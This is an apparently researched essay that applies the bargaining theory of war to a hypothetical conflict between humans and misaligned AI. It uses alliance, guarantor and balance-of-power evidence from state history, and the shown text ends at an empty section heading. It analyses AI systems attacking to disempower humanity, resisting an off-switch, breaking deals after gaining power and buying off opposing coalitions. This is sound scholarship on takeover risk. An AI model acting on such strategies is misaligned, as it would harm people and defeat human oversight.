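# Allies, third parties and the balance of power in bargaining between humans and AI

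## The bargaining model of war and its two players

The bargaining model of war, a theory in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides dispute something valuable, such as territory. They can divide it peacefully or fight for all of it. Because fighting destroys part of it, some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than a war would. Researchers use the model mainly to explain why sides sometimes fight anyway. Some writers on AI safety now apply it to a possible conflict between humans and misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users do not want. Here, a developer is a company or state body that trains and runs AI systems.

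An agreement between two states usually matters to other states too. A weak country that makes peace with a strong one may have allies who would fight beside it, a great power that has promised to punish violations, or neighbours who would unite against a conqueror. These are third parties, actors outside the deal whose conduct affects whether the two sides keep it. A deal between humanity and a single powerful AI system appears to have none. Judging how much that matters requires understanding how a deal works, and how it fails, when there are only two sides.

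### Why a peaceful deal exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions a settlement exists that both sides prefer to a risky and costly fight. Scholars of international relations used to say that rational leaders fight when there is no such settlement. If Fearon is right, they usually have to explain war by showing what stops the two sides from reaching one.

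Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the arithmetic with two states, A and B, and a territory of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. War destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, and the winner takes the rest. War is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These two values add up to 1 − d, while the peaceful shares add up to 1, so the two sides together save d by not fighting.

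A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will accept any division that leaves it at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can be as large as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The shares between those limits form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. At either limit, one side is indifferent. The width of the range is d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

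Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and that war would destroy 20% of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same figures in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's value for war. The largest share A can get without making B prefer war is the rest of the pot, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), or 0.6 in this example.

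This result doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong. If A would win with probability 0.8, the range runs from 0.64 to 0.84, and B still gets something because A would suffer losses in beating B. The bargaining procedure determines where in the range the deal falls. In Powell's version, B makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it concedes exactly what war is worth to A and keeps the whole gain from avoiding war.

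### Why the two sides may fight anyway

Fearon's explanations, as Powell lists them, are private information, indivisible prizes and commitment problems.

Private information can eliminate the bargaining range. If war again destroys 20% of the pot, and A believes it would win with probability 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4, then A demands at least 0.56 and B at least 0.48, which together exceed the whole pot. Neither can simply tell the other its true strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate and so may not be believed. Powell accepts that this happens but doubts that it explains long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted five years or more, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well. He also points to Britain in 1939, which moved towards war as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

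Disputes over indivisible prizes are a version of the commitment problem. Two states that cannot split a holy site could toss a coin for it, and both would prefer that to a war, but neither can commit to accepting a loss, because the loser can still attack.

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Powell traces several kinds of war to commitment problems, including preventive wars, surprise attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that themselves confer power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning, and in all these cases the shift is large and fast. In a preventive war, the declining side attacks before the shift is complete. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 attack on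 an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of the preventive motive.

### A two-round example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not forecasts. Humans and an AI system divide a pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in round one decides who gets both pots and destroys 20% of the value of each. Humans would win that war with probability 0.8. By round two the AI is much stronger, and humans' chance of winning a war has fallen to 0.2.

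War in round one gives humans 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per round, or 1.28 in total. Under peace, the most they can receive in round one is the whole pot, 1. They then bargain from a weaker position in round two, when war would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to them, so an AI that makes the final offer will offer only 0.16. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.16 to humans, so they do better by attacking in round one.

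Both sides lose from this. If the AI gave up all of round one and then left humans 0.28 in round two, humans would do as well as in a war, and with slightly more they would do better. The AI would still keep 0.72, more than the 0.32 it can expect from a war in round one, so it would be willing to promise this. But in round two it will need to leave humans only 0.16, and humans can foresee this. The AI can't compensate them by offering more in round one, because it would already be giving up everything in that round.

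The ceiling of 1.16 assumes that the AI makes the offer in round two. If humans made it, they could hold the AI to its war value of 0.64 and keep 0.36, so peace would be worth 1.36 to them, more than war. In *Causes of War*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use a stricter test, under which war is unavoidable only if no sequence of divisions would keep the peace, whoever makes the offers. The two-round example does not meet this test, but it would with a third round at the same odds as the second. War at the start would then be worth 1.92 to humans, and peace at most 1.72 even if humans made every offer. With enough rounds, any lasting fall of more than 25 percentage points in humans' chance of winning makes war unavoidable, if war destroys 20% of the value of every round.

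Baliga and Sjöström prove a stronger result for disputes that never end. In their model, war harms each side only once, while the winner keeps the prize forever. If both sides care enough about the future, even a small expected shift in power rules out permanent peace. The danger of a power shift therefore depends a good deal on whether war does temporary or permanent damage. A war that permanently ruined the planet would deter humans from a preventive attack far more than one the winner could recover from.

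They also consider whether the rising side could borrow from a third party and pay the declining side in advance. Like the original deal, this fails because the rising side cannot bind itself to keep its promise, in this case to repay the loan. A third party that can lend money but cannot enforce agreements therefore adds little.

The speed of the shift matters too. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational sides may still be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift, and the political scientist Jack Levy's observation that a rapid one leaves the declining side less time to find allies. If Levy is right, outsiders will be hardest to recruit during rapid shifts, when a deal most depends on them.

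### Humans and AI as two players

Goldstein applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much weaker systems because they pose little risk. He excludes vastly stronger ones because a side that can win with almost no losses, as a person can against an anthill, has little reason to bargain. In the terms of the model, d approaches zero and p approaches one, so the bargaining range becomes very narrow and leaves the weaker side almost nothing. The model still covers a wide range of power levels between these extremes, where both sides have something to fear from a fight.

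Within that band he expects the ordinary causes of war to be unusually strong. The two sides would estimate the odds differently, because there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from and a test score does not translate into a chance of victory. Power would shift as developers train systems with more data and computing power, as abilities appear suddenly, and as AI systems help to improve AI systems. Some of the things in dispute would also be sources of power. The clearest case is an off-switch, which weakens an AI that accepts it. Winning the right to improve itself would make an AI stronger. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same problem in civil wars, where a settlement that requires rebels to disarm leaves them exposed to the government.

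Goldstein adds that a war between humans and AI systems could be hard to keep limited. States at war often observe conspicuous limits, such as not crossing a river or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the restraint they want from AI systems.

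In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein use a simpler game. They sort AI systems into low, moderate and high power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, and the article gives the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that could do nothing to prevent a shutdown. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity and may need nothing from it. The article concerns the moderate class, again with wide margins on both sides. Each player either attacks, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals.

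| Payoffs (humans, AIs) | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. If the AIs attack, humans get 1000 instead of 0, and if the AIs don't, humans get 5000 instead of 3000. The same holds for the AIs, so both attack and each gets 1000, when each could have had 3000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from Fearon's model because the players don't divide anything or make offers. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters and concede that other games might fit. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

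To avoid war, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. They think a legal right against being switched off would not be enough, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI capabilities grew, and because it works only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack brings 3999 instead of 5000, no transfer from humans to AIs can satisfy both, because AIs need more than 1000 to stay peaceful and humans need to keep more than 3000. Trade creates new value, so years of small exchanges could make peace worth more than victory. Salib and Goldstein do not think a contract could cover peace itself, because a court cannot enforce a promise not to destroy humanity if nobody is left to sue after a breach. Courts can enforce the small exchanges, but they are human institutions and so belong to one of the two players in the game.

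Both works treat each side as a single actor. Goldstein says his analysis covers one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union of different AIs under some agreement, because the structure of the game matters more than the make-up of the players. Salib and Goldstein follow the standard practice of modelling a whole nation as one player. They argue in a footnote that a single AI player may not be a simplification, because the first artificial general intelligence may be the only AI actor that matters when it appears. It could have millions of copies, but in their view copies with identical goals that can coordinate behave like one decision-maker. The first such system might also crowd out investment in others.

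The footnote presents this as plausible but does not try to prove it. Crowding out is a forecast about an industry, and the game cannot be used to predict whether several comparable AI systems would exist. The footnote also does not cover the human side, where the unity comes from law. The article describes law as coordinating millions of independent people around shared expectations, so that police and governments step in on the owner's side if an AI resists. A dispute between one company and its AI system therefore has many outsiders, nearly all of them potential allies of the company, but the model does not show them as third parties because it treats all humans as a single player.

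Goldstein's own remedies also relax the two-player assumption, since each would be pointless if there were only two players. He suggests building AI systems with varied designs so that it is harder for them to act together, tying each system to a particular human state, and having states commit to intervening against an AI uprising in a weak country.

### The missing outsiders

One can argue from the two-player picture that deals between humanity and a single AI system would be less secure than deals between states, because outsiders help hold states to their agreements and there would be no outsiders to do the same for the AI system. Neither work makes this argument.

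The premise about states rests on history and theory, and it is not obviously true. Baliga and Sjöström, who also assume two unitary actors for simplicity, note that alliances can restrain an aggressor but can equally be offensive and destabilising. The premise about AI is true almost by definition if there is one AI system and humanity acts as one, but it becomes doubtful if there are several AI systems or if companies and governments bargain separately. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else would serve the same purpose as outsiders. Profitable trade might, as might a cap on the growth of AI capabilities, which would remove the power shift itself.

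"Outsider" also covers three roles that affect a deal differently. An ally adds its strength to one side in a conflict, which changes p. A guarantor promises to punish whichever side breaks the deal. This can deter betrayal without changing p, and might make the AI's promise of 0.28 believable. A member of a balancing coalition joins with others against the strongest or most threatening actor. It acts for its own safety and may not care about the terms of the deal.

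An actor suited to one of these roles may be useless in another. A guarantor has to be willing to act against either side, which a committed ally is not. A state or AI system that would never enforce someone else's treaty might still join a coalition if it expected to be the next victim. An ally's help also has to come at the right time. In the two-round example, an ally that strengthened humans only in round one would give them more reason to attack immediately. To protect the peace, it would have to support them in round two, when the AI is strong.

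## What allies, guarantors and norms do for a deal between states

In the two-round example, humans attack in round one because they expect only 0.16 of the second pot and would need 0.28 to keep the peace. An ally can close this gap of 0.12 by strengthening humans in round two, so that the AI has to offer them more. A guarantor can close it by penalizing the AI for breaking a promise. Since 1945 a norm against conquest has also given states some protection, and countries may enforce it without having promised the victim anything.

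### Allies and the odds of a war

Suppose an outsider joins humans in a round-two war with probability q, and its help raises their chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6. War in round two is then worth 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.4q), or 0.16 + 0.32q, to humans, and the AI has to offer them that much to avoid a fight. Humans will keep the peace in round one if the whole first pot, worth 1, plus this offer comes to at least 1.28, the value of attacking. This requires q to be at least 0.375, so the outsider can preserve the peace even if it is more likely to stay out of a war than to join.

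If the outsider's help adds only 0.1 to humans' chance of winning, it raises the AI's offer by at most 0.08. Peace is then worth at most 1.24 to humans, and they still attack even if the outsider is certain to join.

An outsider must therefore be willing to act when the time comes and still be strong enough, after the power shift, for its help to matter. With these numbers, q multiplied by the rise in humans' chance of winning must be at least 0.15. More of one can make up for less of the other, within limits. Help that adds less than 0.15 is not enough even if it is certain. A q below about 0.19 is too low however strong the ally is, because no ally can raise a chance of 0.2 by more than 0.8.

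An alliance can deter an attack only if the potential attacker expects the ally to intervene. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, found that an alliance's effect on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, depends on what the members promise. A promise to defend a potential target makes a dispute less likely, while a promise to support a challenger's attack, or to stay out of it, makes one more likely. Johnson and Leeds (2011), in *Defense Pacts*, examined defence agreements around the world from 1816 to 2001 and also found that other states were less likely to attack countries that had entered one.

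An ally's strength and its willingness to help both seem to matter for deterrence. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a later study by Leeds and her co-authors, covering 1816 to 2000. They found that shared foreign-policy positions matter more when an ally is weak, and that military strength matters more when the allies disagree. States in alliances with a high level of peacetime coordination were also 23% less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than states in alliances with a low level.

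These comparisons involve states that chose their alliances, so they don't isolate the deterrent effect. States that expect conflict have more reason to look for allies, which would hide some of the effect. Potential allies may also avoid partners who look likely to need help, which would exaggerate it.

### How often allies keep their promises

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances vary widely. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cites two early studies in which states honoured only 27% and 23% of the alliances tested by war.

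Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, arrived at a much higher figure by counting only what each treaty required. They found that states kept their promises 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1945. Many treaties limit the promise to a particular adversary or region, and many don't require a partner to fight at all, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking its word.

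Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the rate at which states kept their promises fell to 50%. Storm gives their figure for defence pacts alone as 41.18%, which the later cases lower. The data contain 59 tests of alliances before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onwards. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95%, which matches 6 of the 43 later cases. Since 41.18% matches 42 of all 102 cases, states would have kept 36 of the 59 earlier promises, or 61%.

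Storm argues that counts of this kind understate reliability. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann include only interstate wars with at least 500 battle deaths, and such wars have become less common. Only 19% of the alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test, compared with 53% in the earlier period. An alliance that prevents an attack never enters the data, and attackers may target alliances that already look weak. An ally also counts as keeping its promise only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. If it sends weapons instead, or ends the crisis with a show of force, it counts as having broken its promise.

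The American record depends heavily on these definitions. According to the same data, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945, but Storm finds only five relevant cases. Two come from the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had defence commitments to both countries, so it could not have defended one without fighting the other. Most of its bilateral treaties also require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which doesn't clearly oblige anyone to go to war. The data leave out the one time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attackers were not a state.

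Some of Storm's objections apply equally to the years before 1945, so they cannot explain why the rate fell afterwards. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliance commitments triggered by war over two hundred years. They also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with several members, but trace this to a small number of closely related cases. The low modern figure may therefore reflect a few unusual wars more than a general decline.

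In the two-round example, how far humans' chance of winning must rise to keep the peace depends on which of these rates we use for q. The last column of the table gives the smallest sufficient rise for each rate.

| Estimate | Coverage | Promises kept | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945, several types of treaty | 74.5% | 0.20 |
| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries, alliances that wars called on | About 67% | 0.23 |
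| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003, several types of treaty | 50% | 0.30 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003, defence pacts | 41.18% | 0.36 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003, defence pacts | 13.95% | No rise is enough |

Nobody can infer the value of q for a conflict with AI from the history of states, but one finding from that history is a warning. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break an alliance promise if their power had changed since they made it, and that major powers broke promises more often than minor ones. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners* likewise attributes reliability to strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege, rather than to democratic institutions. A power shift can therefore weaken both of the conditions that an ally has to meet, because the ally's help counts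 for less against a stronger opponent and its reasons for promising help may have disappeared.

### Guarantors and the end of civil wars

If the AI promises humans 0.28 and then leaves them 0.16, it gains 0.12. The promise therefore becomes credible once the AI expects a penalty of at least 0.12 for breaking it. A guarantor that could impose a penalty of 0.3 would need to be at least 40% likely to do so. A penalty of 0.1 would be too small even if it were certain. The guarantor has to meet the same two conditions as the ally, except that its strength is now its ability to hurt the AI after the power shift.

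The best-known evidence that guarantors work comes from civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) notes that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war have to disband or merge their armies, and a side that has disarmed may not survive an attack. Walter argues that both sides foresee this and often keep fighting even after they have settled their other differences. In the bargaining model's terms, the settlement itself causes the power shift.

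She tested the idea on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. To count as successful, a settlement had to come from real bargaining, leave the opposition intact and end the war for at least five years. All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in successful settlements, compared with two of the 35 without one. Many of those 35 never reached serious talks, so the 17 wars in which the sides negotiated make a fairer comparison. These include all six wars with a guarantee and 11 without, of which two ended in successful settlements.

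The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory quite well. The warring parties had no organised armies of their own to disband, so making peace did not expose them to a surprise attack.

Walter also argues that a credible guarantor needs a stake in the outcome, such as investments or old colonial ties, and enough force to punish whichever side cheats. It should also show its resolve, for instance by placing troops where an attacker would have to confront them. In Zimbabwe, the rebel Patriotic Front signed the 1979 settlement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. Some of them guarded the places where the rebels assembled to disarm. Walter describes such a force as a trip wire, since attacking it would risk bringing in the much stronger country behind it.

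Guarantors don't have to be neutral, as long as they would punish the side they favour. Britain's reputation for favouring the white minority seems to have made white Rhodesians more confident that they would survive the transition. Walter suggests that favouring a vulnerable minority can help when the two sides are very unequal. She is more sceptical of guarantees from multilateral bodies, because if any member hesitates, the others' promises can become less believable.

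However, guarantors choose which settlements to back, and may choose those that would have succeeded anyway. Walter replies that among the 17 wars with negotiations, guarantees still predict success, while the length and deadliness of the war do not. This addresses the possibility that guarantees merely follow the start of talks, but it doesn't rule out that guarantors picked the most promising talks.

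Her other reply is that in many negotiations the two sides resolved their political grievances first and then struggled over security. If guarantees were a formality, they should have signed as soon as the grievances were resolved. Uganda's peace accord of December 1985 divided power and created a new national army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and the parties never carried out the terms. In Chad, a government of national unity took office in November 1979. A promised force from Guinea, Benin and Congo did not arrive on schedule, and by March 1980 the government had collapsed.

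These failures support Walter's explanation, but they also make her success rate of 6 out of 6 less informative. She counts Uganda and Chad among the wars without a guarantee, even though outsiders had promised Chad a force. The rate therefore covers only guarantors who turned up, and doesn't measure how often promised guarantors do. Twenty years later, Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had systematically studied how guarantees come about, so it was still hard to say how much of the success was due to selection. Walter also counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as one of the six successes, which is debatable because most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

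It is also unclear how much force a guarantee needs. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* examines whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all, and Walter's own Nicaraguan case raises the same question. The outside forces there were 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers. The settlement also let the Contra rebels police zones covering 20% of the country and let the Sandinistas' army chief keep his post. In Sudan in 1972, the guarantee was little more than a personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, but the new army's southern command drew equally from both sides. Lebanon's 1958 settlement had few such terms, but 14,000 American troops backed it.

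According to Walter, the more power each side keeps under a settlement, the weaker the outside guarantee can be. She still thinks a settlement's internal terms are rarely enough by themselves. In Nigeria, for example, the government offered the Ibo an amnesty and largely Ibo police in their own areas but could not persuade them that they would be safe. Her argument suggests that when few outsiders are available to guarantee a deal, its terms should leave neither side defenceless.

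### The norm against conquest

A norm can protect a state that has no ally or guarantor. If many governments object to conquest, an aggressor may lose trade, face sanctions or find other countries arming its victim. No single government needs to be powerful enough to deter the attack alone. If twelve outsiders would each impose a penalty of 0.02 on the AI with probability 0.5, the expected penalty is 12 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.12, just enough to deter the AI from breaking its promise in the two-round example.

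Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) examines why some states disappear and others survive. Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. About half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but violent state deaths have become rare since 1945. Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival may prefer to leave the buffer alone but fear that the other will seize it first, which is another commitment problem. She credits much of the decline in violent state deaths to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and backed with its own power.

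States have enforced the norm against conquest unevenly. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition expelled Iraqi forces within seven months. No coalition restored South Vietnam after North Vietnam conquered it in 1975. Many governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when some also armed Ukraine. None sent an army to fight on Ukraine's side in either year. Iraq was far weaker than the coalition, while Russia has nuclear weapons. Outsiders may oppose two conquests equally and still punish the stronger conqueror less.

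Another limit is that a norm against one way of taking control may push an aggressor towards another. This norm protects a state's existence more than its government, and Fazal argues that powerful states have sometimes replaced a hostile government where they might once have annexed the country. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, overthrew the government but left Iraq as a state.

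It is also uncertain how much of the decline in conquest the norm explains. Nuclear weapons, the spread of trade and the unusual power of the United States all date from roughly the same period, and any of them could have made conquest less attractive. If American power was the main cause, the history is less encouraging for deals with AI, because the strongest state was the enforcer, whereas in the two-round example the party that outsiders have to restrain becomes the strongest.

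### When allies make war more likely

An ally can also make its partner more willing to attack. Suppose the outsider is certain to help humans in round two, raising their chance of winning to 0.6, so that peace is worth up to 1.48 to them. If it would also join an attack in round one and raise their chance of winning then from 0.8 to 0.95, attacking would be worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.52. Humans would then attack, although they would have kept the peace if the ally had promised to help only in round two. To prevent this, the promise would have to exclude a human first strike but cover an AI that breaks the deal. A treaty that covered only armed attack would not be enough, because the AI could break the deal simply by offering humans less.

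In July 1914 Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, whatever the consequences. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia later that month, and within days Germany was at war with Russia and France. Germany's promise encouraged its ally to take a risk and then drew Germany into the resulting war.

It is less clear that defensive alliances usually have this effect. Johnson and Leeds found that countries with defence pacts were no more likely than others to attack, but Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers contend that defensive alliances provoke conflict. In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, Morrow used a formal model to identify cases that could distinguish provocation from deterrence, then re-analysed both sides' data. His results suggest that alliances provoke only when the opponents have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter when they have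 such a history. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so if this pattern extended to them, a new alliance might be more likely to provoke. But Morrow treats his evidence as suggestive even for states.

States can reduce the danger of being drawn into a war by making vaguer promises. Storm notes that President Eisenhower, whose administration concluded more than a third of America's post-war defence alliances, was careful to avoid commitments that were too constricting. But both the partner and the adversary can see that a vague promise leaves a way out. In the two-round example, a vaguer promise means a lower q.

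Forming an alliance also shifts power, so an adversary may prefer to attack before the alliance takes effect. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why this rarely happens when states create or expand alliances. They argue that the prospective allies can offer their common enemy concessions to make up for what it expects to lose.

For example, suppose that humans will gain an ally in round two that makes their victory certain. War in round two would be worth 0.8 to humans and nothing to the AI, so the AI would offer them 0.8 and keep 0.2. If it attacked in round one, before the ally arrived, it could expect 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32. Humans would therefore have to leave it at least 0.12 of the first pot to keep the peace. They could easily give up that much, since peace would still bring them up to 1.68.

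Benson and Smith show that such bargains are possible only if there are limits on how powerful the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect, and that allies adjust both to avoid provoking an enemy. Outside support for humans would similarly have to be strong enough by round two to protect the deal, without growing so fast that the AI does better by attacking first.

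## When coalitions form against the strongest party

Allies and guarantors act on a promise. States have also fought aggressors to defend victims they had promised nothing, because they expected the aggressor to turn on them next. If states did this reliably, a weak party could count on help without a treaty.

Political scientists use the term balancing for joining a coalition against the strongest party. A state can also bandwagon by joining the strongest party for safety or a share of the gains, or pass the buck by staying out and hoping others will do the balancing. In June 1940 Britain was balancing against Germany, while Italy bandwagoned by declaring war on France, which Germany had almost defeated.

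The Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Germany is harder to classify. It turned Hitler westward, left Britain and France to fight him and gave Stalin eastern Poland. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, asks whether this was bandwagoning or buck-passing, and thinks the two are almost the same when a state aims to divert an attack.

### Power, threat and profit

The best-known argument that states will balance against the strongest comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them, so in Waltz's view their first concern is to keep their position. A state that is free to choose will therefore join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one threatens it. The theory predicts that balances of power will keep forming, but not what a particular state will do.

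In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argues that states ally against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful. A state is threatening if it is powerful, close, well equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. The threat Germany posed helps explain why the coalitions against it in both world wars grew much larger than they needed to be, which would be odd if states simply joined the weaker side. Walt surveyed alliances in the Middle East and found that states balanced against a threat far more often than they bandwagoned, or sided with it. He expects less balancing when a state is too weak to affect the result, when it has no credible allies, or when the war is nearly over.

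If Waltz is right, the most capable AI system would attract opposition because of its capability alone. Under Walt's theory, even a very powerful system might attract very little opposition if it seemed harmless.

Schweller objects that Walt's method is biased toward finding balancing. Walt studied states that faced a serious external threat and defined bandwagoning as giving in to it. This leaves out unthreatened states that joined the stronger side to gain something, which Schweller compares to jackals following a lion. In his view, balancing requires sacrifice and states do it only when they must, while bandwagoning usually requires little and promises a reward.

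Schweller's examples show how a strong state can buy off a coalition before it forms. Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France offered England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. He also won over Sweden and several German princes, and the Austrian emperor agreed to stay neutral. In 1807 Napoleon defeated Russia at Friedland and then offered the tsar new territory in return for an alliance. By February 1814 Napoleon did face a coalition with twice his forces, but Schweller argues that it formed only because Napoleon had attacked his own allies and neutral states.

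These cases were chosen to make a point, so they show that bandwagoning for gain happens but not how common it is. Bandwagoning can also turn out badly, as it did for Italy after 1940. Schweller claims more generally that a state's choice depends on whether it likes the existing order. Satisfied states defend that order even when its defenders are already the stronger side, and dissatisfied states join whoever seems able to overturn it.

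Domestic problems also affect how states respond to threats. Carter (2022) found that weak states ally with neighbouring aggressors when they face an external threat, especially during domestic strife. According to E-IR's *Review*, Schweller's later book, *Unanswered Threats* (2006), looks to domestic politics to explain why states can see a danger clearly and still do too little about it. This is a reason for caution about models that treat humanity as a single player, since a divided humanity might fail to balance even if every government recognised the threat.

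### Why bystanders wait

Buck-passing can defeat a coalition that would benefit every member. Suppose an aggressor threatens several states. Each would lose 10 if the aggressor won, and any one of them could stop it but would lose 4 in doing so. Each would rather lose 4 than 10, but would prefer that another state act. If they cannot coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each will stay out just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. With two states, each stays out 40% of the time, and nobody acts 16% of the time. With five, each stays out about 80% of the time, and nobody acts about 32% of the time.

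The opposite error is to follow an ally into a war that one would rather have avoided. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this chain-ganging. They note that Waltz's theory allows either error when there are several great powers, and so cannot predict which to expect. They argue that the error states make depends on whether their leaders think attackers or defenders have the military advantage.

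If attack looks easy, an ally may collapse within weeks, so its partners feel they must join at once. If defence looks easy, the ally can probably hold out and fighting will bring heavy losses, so waiting seems safe. European leaders thought attack had the advantage before 1914 and defence had it in the 1930s. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Christensen and Snyder argue that leaders misjudged the military balance both times. The trenches of the First World War favoured defenders, and in 1940 France fell in about six weeks.

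*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) disputes half of this account, arguing that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War is not an example of it. The explanation of buck-passing could still hold. If it applies to AI, bystanders would be slowest to help when they wrongly thought the target of a takeover could hold out alone.

Waltz believed that when there are only two great powers, neither can rely on anyone else to check the other. Two rival AI systems might watch each other closely for the same reason. Each would then have a motive to oppose the other's expansion, but not necessarily to leave anything for humans.

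### What happened outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from modern Europe, where Spain, France and Germany each tried to dominate the continent and failed. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little et al., 2007) tests whether the theory also holds elsewhere. It compares eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

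In each case the researchers asked whether states resisted a potential hegemon, by forming alliances or strengthening themselves, and whether their resistance worked. States often tried to balance, but Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin still came to dominate their neighbours. They concluded that international systems have no general tendency towards balance.

They give several reasons for these failures. States left the fighting to one another. Rulers found it hard to copy a rival's successful reforms because reform threatened powerful groups at home. Rulers were also often unsure which neighbour was the real danger until it was too late. A state that feared Assyria might have had good reason to fear a nearer state more.

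Qin's conquest of China shows how these problems combine. *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), a chapter in the book that grew out of the same project, covers the conquest. Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it, but Qin broke them up with bribes, threats and separate deals, and its reforms gave it a larger and better organised army. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the six remaining major states one after another.

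According to Wohlforth and colleagues, one state was most likely to dominate when it could govern what it conquered, so that each victory added to its strength, and when no new great power arrived from outside the system. In Europe, outside powers often did arrive. Russia and later the United States entered European wars from the edge of the system and helped to defeat the leading power.

Both conditions could plausibly hold for AI. A system that could run many copies of itself might govern captured territory or infrastructure more cheaply than any empire. No new power could arrive from an outside region, although developers might create one by training another AI system.

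The researchers were testing a claim that Waltz's followers had presented as close to universal, so a few clear failures are enough to refute it, though eight cases are too few to show how often balancing succeeds. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books on the subject, similarly concludes that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory, although a weaker one might hold. A weak party may therefore see a coalition form against the strongest state, but it can't rely on that happening.

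### When strong rivals need a weak actor

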